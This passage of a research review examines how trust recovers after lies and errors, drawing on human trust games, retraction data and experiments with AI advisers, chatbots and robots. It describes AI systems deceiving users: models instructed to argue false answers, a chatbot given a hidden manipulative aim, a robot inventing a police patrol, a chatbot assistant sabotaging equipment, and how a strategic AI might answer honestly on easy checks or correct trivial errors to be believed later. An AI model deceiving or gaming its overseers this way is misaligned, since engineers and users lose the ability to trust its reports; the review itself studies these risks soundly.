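| New promise after lies | | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.08 |

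The lies persuaded more people to pass in round 2 but made no difference by round 3, and the gap opened only after that. This is odd from a Bayesian point of view, because the lies should have damaged the partner's reputation most as soon as they were discovered. A likely explanation is that both groups were wary in round 3 but then interpreted the partner's good conduct differently. Someone who thinks the partner is a schemer can see a return of $9 as bait, which is how Sobel's enemy would use it. Schweitzer and colleagues themselves suggest that the lies showed the partner had taken the money on purpose, much as the work log did in the code example.

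The lies also cost people money. Average earnings imply that the deceived participants passed about 66% of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 45% for the others, so more of them had lost their $6. The experiment didn't vary that loss separately from the lies. The loss may not have been the main cause, because participants who had trusted early and lost money tended to trust more in later rounds too.

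### Why the long-run figure is an extrapolation

Nobody played a long run. Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to the choices in rounds 3 to 6, on a scale that converts to probabilities. Apart from a term for each person's general readiness to trust, the height of the curve in round r is

A − B × e^(−s(r − 3)).

Here B is how far trust in round 3 falls below its eventual ceiling A, and s is the speed of recovery. Over the rounds, the second term shrinks towards zero and trust approaches A. The long-run effect of 0.37 is the difference between the ceilings for people who were lied to and people who were not.

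Each of those ceilings is estimated from four rounds of choices, and a curve of this shape always has a ceiling. Over four rounds, a person whose trust has stopped recovering looks much like one whose trust is recovering slowly. The standard error of the estimated gap is 0.17, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 0.04 to 0.70. The figures for rounds 5 and 6 come from the same curve, but the researchers could compare it with real choices in those rounds, and it was never wrong by more than six percentage points. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that lies slowed the recovery of trust over four rounds of good behaviour, but the paper's conclusion that such trust "never fully recovers" goes beyond that evidence.

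Even if the estimate is right, it falls far short of permanent disbelief, because about 52% of deceived participants would go on passing, compared with 89% of the others. A partner who lied and sent no later message earned $9.24 more over the first two rounds than one who took the money in silence, then $7.56 less over the next four. At the estimated ceilings, the liar would lose another $3.33 in each round after that, so the lies would stop being profitable at around round 7. If nobody had ever passed to the liar again, it would have lost $8.04 a round. People punish liars, but the punishment is less than half as severe as the one threatened in the repeated-game models.

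One prediction of those models did hold, at least in direction. Participants became less willing to pass when the researchers announced that round 7 would be the last. The models predict this because a partner has less reason to share when no rounds remain.

### What a true promise was worth

The closest thing to a report in this experiment is the partner's promise before round 3, "I give you my word. I will always return $9 every round". The promise was nonbinding but true. A participant who passed got $9 instead of $6, so each extra pass gained $3. Among people whom the partner had treated badly without lying, the promise raised the passing rate by 0.58, so it was worth about $1.74 to them on average in that round. Among people who had been lied to, it raised the rate by only 0.07 and was worth about $0.21, so the earlier lies had removed 88% of the true promise's value.

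That number should not be applied to other settings. The participants could not know that the promise was true, and if it had been false, their disbelief would have saved them money. But the number directly measures the loss that the models describe, and it is much larger than the loss of general trust in the partner's conduct.

After a few rounds the promise hardly mattered, because people could see what the partner did, but it still affected their opinion of the partner. In a survey after the last round, participants rated the partner's honesty, integrity and reliability, and how far they trusted it. A partner who had never lied scored 3.48 out of 7 without the promise and 4.77 with it. A partner who had lied scored 2.21 without the promise and 2.65 with it, despite keeping the new promise just as faithfully. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm gains reputation whenever it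 keeps a promise that customers doubted, but here the promise raised the liar's score less, even though people had more reason to doubt the liar.

The apology alone raised passing by 0.06 in round 3, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Theory predicts this result for an apology that costs nothing.

Schweitzer and colleagues point out that their design favours the recovery of trust, because participants saw the partner's good conduct even in rounds when they had refused to pass. The user in *The Confidence Game* gets no such information once she stops delegating. In that respect, the experiment probably understates how long distrust lasts.

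### Who forgives

Averages hide large differences between people. *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery* (Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood, 2010) found that people who think moral character can change are more likely to trust again after an apology and good behaviour than people who think it is fixed. The researchers could also induce either belief by having volunteers read an essay arguing for it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *I'm sorry, I've changed, I promise*. The volunteers then played a similar $6 game against a computer posing as a partner. In that account, the partner's offence was keeping the money for a couple of rounds, not lying, and it then apologised and promised to do better.

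In most of the models, a sender's type never changes, so old evidence stays relevant. If people think types can change, they should give more weight to recent conduct, and even a reputation of zero can recover. The 2010 result fits this well.

*Perceptions of High Integrity Can Persist After Deception* (Haselhuhn, Schweitzer, Kray and colleagues, 2017), a later experiment on lies in negotiations, found that people who believed negotiators' abilities and characteristics were fixed kept their good opinion of a counterpart after learning of the deception. People who believed these could change thought less of the counterpart. Despite seeming to conflict, this finding and the one from the money game agree if a belief in fixed character makes first impressions last, since the first impression was bad in the money game and good in the negotiation.

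A Bayesian who is sure that character is fixed would treat a proven lie as more informative about the future, but the people with fixed views did not even see the deception as an ethical violation. The order of events may therefore matter in a way that the models leave out. A source that lies early may have more trouble recovering than one that tells the same lie after making a good impression.

### Dishonesty, incompetence and denial

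The trust game compares lying with silence, so it cannot show whether people treat a lie differently from an honest mistake. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) came closer to that comparison in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. They asked 200 students to judge an accountant's filmed job interview. The recruiter mentioned a report that she had understated a client's income on a tax return at her last firm. She was said to have done this through ignorance of the tax code in one version and intentionally in the other. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility.

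In a second study, 444 students saw the same films and then read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found her guilty or innocent. These are the average ratings of her integrity, out of 7:

| Accusation | Ruling | She apologised | She denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | None | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Intentional | None | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Lack of knowledge | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 |
| Intentional | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 |
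| Lack of knowledge | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| Intentional | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 |

Admitting a mistake did little harm to how people saw her integrity, while admitting dishonesty did a great deal. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that most people think an honest person never acts dishonestly, whereas a dishonest person often acts honestly when it suits them. People therefore treat a single dishonest act as proof of dishonesty, but learn little about someone's character from a single honest act. They assume the reverse about competence, because skilled people sometimes fail but unskilled people can't produce a skilled performance.

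People seem to make those assumptions about honesty without any mathematics, and the assumptions are close to the ones in the models, where one lie exposed Sobel's enemy and the engineer learned nothing from fifty correct "safe" reports.

The third row of the table is the most useful for judging AI reports. When the board found that the accountant had made the error and that her denial was false, her integrity rating fell to 2.62, about the same as if she had falsified the return on purpose. The false denial made students see a failure of competence as a failure of honesty. The ruling's wording may have contributed a little, because it used the word "malfeasance" even when the accusation was only one of ignorance. But students who read the same ruling after an apology still gave her 4.60, so the wording cannot account for most of the drop.

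When the board found her guilty of a deliberate offence, the students were less willing to hire her if she had falsely denied it than if she had apologised. Their willingness was 2.82 out of 7 after a false denial and 4.07 after an apology. Their rating of her integrity was no lower after the false denial, but it had little further to fall. If the question was never settled, denying a deliberate offence brought an integrity rating of 4.39, compared with 2.73 for an apology. Kim and colleagues worry that this pattern in the integrity ratings rewards people for lying.

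These results also help explain why an apology had no effect in the money game. Everyone in that game had already seen what the partner did. In the interview the facts were in doubt, so an apology was also a confession and gave the students new information. Schweitzer and colleagues also note that the accountant's apology, unlike the one in the money game, contained a promise about the future.

Later studies have repeated the main pattern. Kim, Cooper and colleagues, in *Repairing trust with individuals vs. groups*, found it both in people judging alone and in groups. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, adapted the interview for 204 employees in Switzerland. They tested only a failure of competence, and trust was again higher after an apology than after a denial. Favourable news about the candidate then raised trust by a similar amount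 in both cases, so the initial gap remained. Fuoli and colleagues describe the advantage of denial after integrity failures as a consistent finding in experiments on trust between individuals.

The effect of an apology is less clear-cut for organisations. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, calls apology a "double-edged sword" after an ethical failure. People found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal, which helped restore trust, but apologising also had a separate effect that reduced trust. All of these studies measure opinions of a stranger or an organisation after a short scenario, and people may take an apology from a machine differently.

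### Lies told to help the listener

Some lies make people more willing to trust the liar with money. In *Prosocial lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) told participants about a partner who had seen a coin land on heads and then reported the result to someone else. When the lie was helpful, reporting "tails" cost the partner 25 cents and was likely to gain the listener a dollar. Among participants who had received this lie themselves and then learned all the facts, 56% trusted the partner in a money game, compared with 32% of those who had received a selfish truth.

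Another of their experiments varied honesty and motive independently, so that a truth or a lie could be either generous or selfish. About 47% of participants trusted a generous partner and 25% trusted a selfish one, and whether the partner had lied made almost no difference. In a trust game, participants have to judge whether their partner will share, and a generous liar is likely to do so.

An engineer reading a test report needs to judge whether it is true. Levine and Schweitzer designed the Rely-or-Verify game to study this kind of judgment. A partner reports whether the amount of money in a jar is odd or even. The participant gets $1.50 for relying on a true report, nothing for relying on a false one, and $1 after paying to have it checked. On average, relying earns more than checking only if the report is more than two thirds likely to be true. The partner earns most when the participant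 relies on a false report.

Before playing one of the two games, 457 participants saw how their partner had behaved in four earlier rounds of the coin game. The partner had either told helpful lies every time or told the truth every time, even when it hurt the listener:

| Partner's record | Passed money in the trust game | Relied on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 40% | 57% |
| Helpful lies | 57% | 37% |

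The same record had opposite effects in the two games. When the next report was true, people who relied on it earned 50 cents more than people who checked, so the report was worth an average of about 29 cents to those who had seen the honest record and 19 cents to those who had seen the lies. Emma Levine later wrote in *Chicago Booth Review* that a lie makes the listener less likely to believe the liar, whatever the motive.

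This limits what we can learn about reports from the seven-round experiment. Participants who refused to pass may have doubted the partner's word or only its generosity, and the partner made no further claims after round 3. Rely-or-Verify is closer to the engineer's decision. It also suggests that a record of lying does not always lower belief below its starting point. In a pilot study where participants knew nothing about their partner, 31% relied on the report, which is not statistically different from the 37% who did so after helpful lies. The pilot used a different group of people, so the comparison is rough, but the liars seem to have lost the extra trust that an honest record earns and to have been treated as strangers again.

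People might therefore like an AI that flatters them or spares their feelings, but still check what it says. This supports Anthropic's decision to rule out even white lies for Claude.

### Retracted papers

Retractions of scientific papers provide evidence from outside laboratory experiments. Journals retract papers for both fraud and honest error, and the reason is often on record, so the effects of the two can be compared. A retraction doesn't change the author's other papers, so a fall in citations of those papers shows that other scientists see the author differently.

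Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. Citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% on average. Eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but there was no sign of such a difference after honest mistakes.

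Bayes' rule can produce this pattern. Proof of fraud lowers everyone's reputation for honesty to about the same low level, so scientists with the best reputations lose the most. An error that an honest scientist could easily have made is weak evidence about honesty, whoever made it.

A 10% loss is much smaller than the collapse in Sobel's model or the 88% fall in the value of a promise. One reason may be that readers of an old paper have other evidence, such as later experiments that agree with it, just as the engineer's own test kept a doubtful AI's reports useful. Citations are also an imperfect measure of belief, because scientists sometimes cite work without checking it or in order to disagree with it.

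Blame is harder to assign when a team wrote the paper. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, found that retractions did little harm to the earlier work of eminent co-authors, while less eminent ones suffered substantial losses, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. In fraud cases, however, eminent scientists suffer the heavier penalty. Both findings make sense if readers who don't know who was at fault suspect the person with the weaker record, and blame the eminent author only when there is evidence of misconduct.

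Reporting one's own error may prevent the loss altogether. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, found that citations to an author's earlier papers normally fell by 6.9% a year after a retraction, but did not fall when the authors had reported the error themselves. Part of the reason must be that people who report their own errors have usually made honest ones. Self-reporting is therefore evidence that an error was honest, since a fraudster has much more to lose by drawing attention to a false result. Unlike the accountant's apology, it comes before any accusation, when the person might still have escaped detection by staying silent.

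## Experiments on people misled by an AI

People may react differently to a machine that misleads them than to a person who does. Researchers have tested this with language models, simulated classifiers and robots, mostly in sessions under an hour. In many of these experiments, participants could see that the AI was wrong but could not tell whether it had lied.

### An adviser that is always wrong

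*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on how an adviser's record affects whether people follow its advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was usually one of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was correct.

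The first four conversations gave the adviser a record. It argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant. The last three columns show how often participants switched to its answer:

| Experiment | Saw the correct answer after each conversation | Average confidence in own fifth answer | Adviser previously always right | Previously right half the time | Previously never right |
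|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because participants were randomly assigned to see the correct answers or not. Its fifth question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, so every adviser now argued for a wrong answer. Among people who had seen the correct answers, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the adviser with the perfect record persuaded 38% and the always-wrong adviser 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

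People therefore learned to discount a bad adviser, but only when someone showed them its errors. In most of the economic models, the receiver sees those errors automatically. The 67% also shows how much a good record helps a sender deceive. These people gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of, much as the receiver in Sobel's model follows an enemy that has told the truth for three rounds.

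The first experiment gives a rough idea of how earlier deception affects true reports, because the adviser's fifth answer was correct for about half of the participants. The published percentages imply that 15 of the 16 people whose adviser had always been right switched their answers after true advice. When the adviser had been wrong four times, only about half of roughly 20 people did. The researchers estimated that people this unsure of their answers would switch about 40% of the time by chance, so true advice had lost most of its effect. False advice lost less, with the share of people switching falling from 96% to about three quarters. The samples are small, and Jones and colleagues had predicted the opposite pattern. But when they measured changes in confidence instead of changes of answer, the difference between true and false advice was barely statistically significant.

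On a two-option question, an adviser known to be wrong every time is as useful as one that is always right, because the listener can choose the other answer. Yet 61% of people in the first experiment followed an adviser that had just given them four wrong answers out of four. They may have found its arguments convincing, or doubted that four errors were strong evidence about the fifth answer.

### Doubt without distrust

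Even without feedback, people noticed some of the falsehoods. In the second experiment, the adviser's first argument persuaded 88% of those who disagreed with it when it was true and 54% when it was false. At the end, participants also said the always-wrong adviser had made more errors than the always-right one, yet they followed both equally often on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This caution was reasonable, since people were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

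People can act on an AI's errors when they are certain of them. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge a simulated AI's identifications of shapes or animals, some familiar, such as circles or cats, and others obscure or invented. The researchers gave no feedback, but participants could recognise errors on the familiar items themselves. When the AI began to get those items wrong, people also agreed with it less often about unfamiliar ones. An engineer could do the same by asking an AI about code she already understands, though a strategic AI might recognise the easy cases and report honestly on those.

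In a small pilot for *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbot advice on computer security, some participants followed advice even though they distrusted it. Another participant said their trust was "shattered" after poor navigation advice and a wrong answer about passwords.

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, some of the advisers were other participants. On the first question, before any adviser had a record, the AI won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it and human advisers won over 50%, so the AI had more influence to lose. On the fifth question, the AI's success rate was 55% when it had been wrong about two of the first four, compared with 90% after a perfect record. For human advisers the rates were 45% and 51%, a difference that could easily be chance.

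Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and mostly falls from there. Their third experiment complicates this, because people relied much more on the always-right adviser if they had seen its answers confirmed. Confirmation seems to have raised reliance in that experiment, and errors to have lowered it.

Participants did all of this in a single sitting and received no payment for correct answers. People with money or a working program at stake might check more carefully.

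### Wrong answers and hidden aims

The participants saw that the adviser's answers were wrong but had no proof of intent. At the end of the first experiment, they rated two explanations for its false statements on seven-point scales. Those with the always-wrong adviser gave 5.7 to honest error and 5.9 to instructions to mislead. The second explanation was correct, and the model could have answered the questions properly without those instructions. The fall in reliance was therefore a response to the adviser's bad record, and it might have been just as large for an incompetent adviser with the same record.

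Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 adults in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They had given the chatbot a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 participants, a system called DISARM interrupted after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled each manipulative reply. Opening a label showed the manipulative phrase, the tactic behind it and the aim it might serve.

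On a scale from 0 to 100, people without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot promoted. People with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their opinions.

The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM based its warnings on that plan, which an ordinary user can't see. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either. The experiment therefore tests something like the engineer's work log, except that the log is always accurate. A warning system that had to guess tactics from the text would miss some manipulation and flag some honest replies.

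After the conversation, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot's aim had been. Participants had rated its advice just before this and now rated it again, from 1 to 7:

| | No warnings, before | No warnings, after | Warnings, before | Warnings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| The advice was helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
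| I plan to act on at least some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

People thought less of advice they had already received once they learned its aim. Yet among people who hadn't been warned, the average intention to act on it fell only from 4.24 to 3.63, close to the middle of the scale. Some of them may have judged that parts of the advice were sound whatever the motive. Participants also only stated their intentions, and nobody checked what they later did.

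The two groups still disagreed once both knew the aim. Perhaps people learned from the warnings exactly how particular sentences influenced them, which they could not learn from a single announcement at the end. Or the people without warnings may have partly come to accept the chatbot's view and so found its advice more reasonable. The researchers did not ask about the belief again after the reveal, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point shift remained.

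Before the reveal, people with warnings rated the chatbot 1.8 points lower for being ethical and 1.0 point lower for being capable than people without them did. Even so, they seldom confronted it. They offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages, and they disputed its claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives.

Trust in AI assistants generally also fell between the start of the study and the end, after the reveal:

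| | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 to 5.04 | 5.22 to 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 to 4.54 | 4.61 to 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 to 4.52 | 4.83 to 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 to 2.99 | 3.47 to 3.07 |

Perceived honesty fell the most, as one would expect after people learned that an AI had hidden aims. The belief that AI assistants have users' interests in mind fell clearly only among people who had received warnings. Smith, Eslami and colleagues attribute the general decline to contact with a manipulative AI. But everyone in the study talked to that AI and then heard that researchers had programmed it to manipulate them. Because no group talked to an honest chatbot, we can't tell how much of the decline came from the conversation, the announcement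 or answering the same questions twice.

A warning about deception may matter a good deal by itself, because it can lower trust even in an honest source. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied the displays that automated vehicles use to communicate with people outside them. Participants whom the researchers had told that deception was possible trusted the display less than other participants did, whether or not it deceived them.

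### Apologies from a robot that lied

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, asked people to drive a friend to hospital in a simulated emergency. A robot assistant falsely told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay below the speed limit. When the drivers arrived, the robot either apologised in one of several ways or did not mention the deception, and the researchers then measured trust again.

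No apology fully restored drivers' trust in the robot that had lied to them. A bare "I'm sorry" that did not admit to lying worked best. Among apologies that admitted the deception, the most effective explained that the robot had been trying to stop the driver from speeding.

A driver who hears only "I'm sorry" can assume that the sensors failed. The robot told everyone the same falsehood, so the advantage of the vague apology suggests that people forgive an apparent malfunction more readily than an admitted lie. This is discouraging for anyone who wants AI systems to be candid about deception. Kim and colleagues similarly found that admitting dishonesty did more harm than denying it when nobody could establish the facts.

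Denial can backfire when people have seen the offence. In *"I Don't Believe You"*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise to them. The robot presented the breach as a failure of either competence or integrity, then apologised or denied responsibility. People were most likely to retaliate in the game when the breach seemed to be one of integrity and the robot denied responsibility. An apology helped when they attributed the breach to incompetence. Denial similarly harmed the accountant in the human experiments after a ruling showed it was false.

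Deception and error may also damage different kinds of trust. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a robot that simply handed over an object with one that playfully tricked people first, as Turkish ice cream sellers do. People rated the trickster lower for reliability, ethics, transparency and benevolence, but slightly higher for competence, and they enjoyed it more. A successful trick shows skill, unlike an error such as a clumsy handover. The engineer might likewise conclude that an AI that hid a flaw from her is very good at finding flaws, but this would help her only if she could see what it had found.

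None of these experiments separates the effect of deception from the effect of error. That would require keeping the false report and its consequences the same and changing only the cause. Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, proposed such a comparison for a search-and-rescue task. The robot's failures would do equal damage, but some would come from poor performance and others from a breach of moral trust. Rogers and colleagues come close, but their robot's explanation changed along with the apparent cause.

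### Repairing trust after errors

Most research on repairing trust concerns mistakes. In the shapes and animals experiment, after the simulated AI's period of inaccuracy, participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, a notice that the developers had updated the model, or nothing. The AI then became accurate again for everyone. The update notice raised trust above its original level. An apology was the next most effective, followed by a promise, no message, and finally a denial.

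The ranking makes sense if people consider whether the old errors are still evidence about the system. An update implies that the model is now different, whereas a person who apologises is still the same person. Haselhuhn and colleagues found something comparable among people who believed that character can change. The update notice in Pareek and colleagues' experiment was true, but a developer could send the same notice without having fixed anything. The notice therefore gives the engineer a reason to test the model again, but little reason to trust it before she has.

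Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot violated people's trust three times, and no repair strategy fully restored their view of its ability or integrity. In another study in the same series, attempts at repair affected trust only after the second violation. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people were less willing to give the robot another task after it had failed twice. Pessimistic participants wanted to see the robot correct its work and gave less weight to its expressions of regret, while optimistic ones tended to forgive a single failure whether or not it apologised.

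A correction can do more than an apology because the user can act on it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, a correction came from Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot. All three were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs. Drew scored 5.59 out of 7 for trustworthiness when it corrected itself and about 4.8 when another source corrected it.

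Several participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. This fits the evidence on scientists, whose earlier papers lost no citations when they reported their own errors. But a scientist who reports an error usually gives up something valuable, and Drew gave up nothing. A strategic AI could correct a few harmless mistakes to be believed about something important. Sen and Lee also describe self-correction as leaving credibility undamaged, but they showed only that Drew was rated more credible after self-correction than after correction by someone else. They measured credibility only at the end and had no group in which the error went uncorrected.

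An explanation can help as well. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tracked trust during a firefighting game of about 20 minutes. Halfway through, the player's robot teammate refused a call for help because it was rescuing someone else. It told half of the 38 players "I'm busy" and gave the other half the real reason. These are their average ratings of trust, from 1 to 10:

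| | Just before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Real reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Results from a longer questionnaire were less encouraging. Between the start and the end of the session, trust fell by 5.8 points out of 100 among players who heard the reason and by 6.4 among those who didn't. Webb and colleagues stress that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are almost the same size. The refusal was also justified, so the experiment provides little evidence about explanations for a lie, which would come from an AI that had already lied about its work.

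*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathetic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. Users broadly preferred the explanatory ones, but they could not agree on a suitable apology for hallucinations, in which a language model makes something up. The study had no condition without an apology, and some participants complained that the chatbot's replies were too long.

### How soon the researchers asked

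One reason these results are hard to reconcile is that the researchers measured different things at different moments:

| What went wrong | What the researchers measured | When |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser argued for wrong answers | Reliance, then ratings | On the following questions, within minutes |
| A chatbot pursued a hidden aim | Beliefs, ratings and intention to act | Just after the conversation; all but beliefs again after the reveal |
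| A driving assistant invented a police patrol | Trust | Right after the robot's response |
| A classifier got familiar items wrong | Agreement with it, and trust | During and after the next run of accurate answers |
| A robot refused to help | Trust | Repeatedly until the end of a 20-minute game |
| A chatbot made a false health claim | Trust | Shortly after the correction |

The effect of timing is clearest in an experiment by Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), reported in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified for either military security or social media moderation. For most participants, the AI raised one false alarm, which was either serious or minor. People then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came on the last image, compared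 with 3.35 when a minor error came on that image. The differences were statistically significant only in the military setting.

Freel and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest event. They also mention earlier work by Rossi and colleagues that found the opposite, with severe errors doing more damage at the start of an interaction. Their own result may have a simpler explanation, which is that people who saw the error on the first image then watched the AI get 13 images right before the researchers asked about trust, while people who saw it on the last image were asked right after it. Trust in the firefighting robot was also lowest right after the refusal and rose steadily as the robot helped again. A rating taken immediately after a failure may therefore reflect the shock more than how people will treat the AI later.

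Recovery of this kind requires people to keep watching. The firefighters could not put out some of the fires without the robot, and participants in the DISARM study had to send the chatbot at least seven messages. Smith, Eslami and colleagues point out that their design could not measure when people would have left. Outside the laboratory, a user who catches an AI in a lie can stop using it and learn nothing more about the AI, as in the models of self-sustaining distrust.

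## Evidence on whether distrust spreads to other AI systems

An engineer who drops an AI because it lied still needs her code checked, probably by another AI. She might try the same model in a new conversation, the developer's next version, another of its products or a rival's system. If she discounts all their reports, she loses the value of many honest reports because of one lie, but if she discounts none, the same model may deceive her again under another name.

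### How much one lie reveals about other systems

A spillover is a change in trust towards one system caused by the behavior of another. It should be larger when the two systems are more likely to be of the same type. Copies of one model run on the same weights, the numbers set by training, so they share dispositions. Two models from one developer may share data and training methods, and models from different developers usually share less.

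Suppose the engineer was 95% sure that each of two AIs was honest. Let c be the chance that their common training gives them the same type. Otherwise, their types are independent. If her opinion of the first AI falls to h₁, her opinion of the second should become

c × h₁ + (1 − c) × 0.95.

In the code example, a report from an unblemished AI is worth 0.54. With some invented values of c, the second AI's reports would be worth this much after a false report by the first:

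| Second AI | Chance of a shared type (c) | After one unexplained false "safe" | After a proven lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | 100% | 0.06 | 0 |
| Next version | 50% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Another product from the same developer | 20% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Unrelated system | 0% | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Once the first AI is proven to have lied, the second AI's reports become worthless if c exceeds about 35%. It is therefore rational for some distrust to spread even between systems that are probably unrelated, because the engineer needs to be very sure before she deploys.

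The *DecepEval* results complicate the choice of c in two ways. Inducements raised deception in all nine models, so a lie by one company's model is some evidence about a rival's. But the same model could behave very differently with and without an inducement, so a lie told under one company's instructions is weaker evidence about that model in another company's product. A lie is the strongest evidence about later reports in the same conversation, because the instructions and incentives that produced it are still in place.

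### Failures of government algorithms

People generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, as Longoni, Cian and Kyung showed in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), across 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had fallen from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. In another experiment, people who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap.

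The cause seems to be that people see algorithms as more alike than human employees. Longoni and colleagues asked participants how similar the algorithms or employees doing such work were to one another, and algorithms scored 5.60 and employees 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures. How much participants knew about AI made no difference.

In a further experiment, some participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that these had very little in common. The expected failure of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the 4.45 for a person. Everyone in these experiments had read about a failure, so without this result, the gap between the algorithm and the person might have reflected only a low opinion of algorithms in general. Putting a person in charge of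 the final decision also removed the gap.

The failure also made people less willing to use the service. Parents rated whether they would apply for family welfare payments on a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply". Those who had read about another state's faulty algorithm scored 3.97 if their own state used an algorithm, compared with 2.93 for those who had read about a faulty employee and whose state would use an employee. These were stated intentions, but they suggest people might forgo money they need because a different system failed elsewhere.

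Longoni and colleagues point out that government algorithms are unlikely to be similar, since agencies build their own or hire different contractors. Treating different chatbots as alike may be sound, however, because two products with different names can run on the same underlying model.

Distrust can also spread too far from one task to another within the same system. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, and so concluded too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. An AI that miscounts the files in a folder may still be good at finding security flaws. But a false claim to have read those files bears on whether the AI can be believed about anything.

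### One assistant's misconduct

The government algorithms had made errors, but Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether distrust also spreads after deliberate misconduct. In their first study, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant intentionally downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its colleagues' work suffered, and many of them were scolded. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

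Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do various bad things, such as breaking the law, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. The second study, with 684 people, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the sabotage than after the neutral story:

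| Assistant | Group | Rise for the assistant | Rise for the group | Group's rise as a share of the assistant's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unnamed | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human, unnamed | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| AI, named | All AIs | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Human, named | All humans | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

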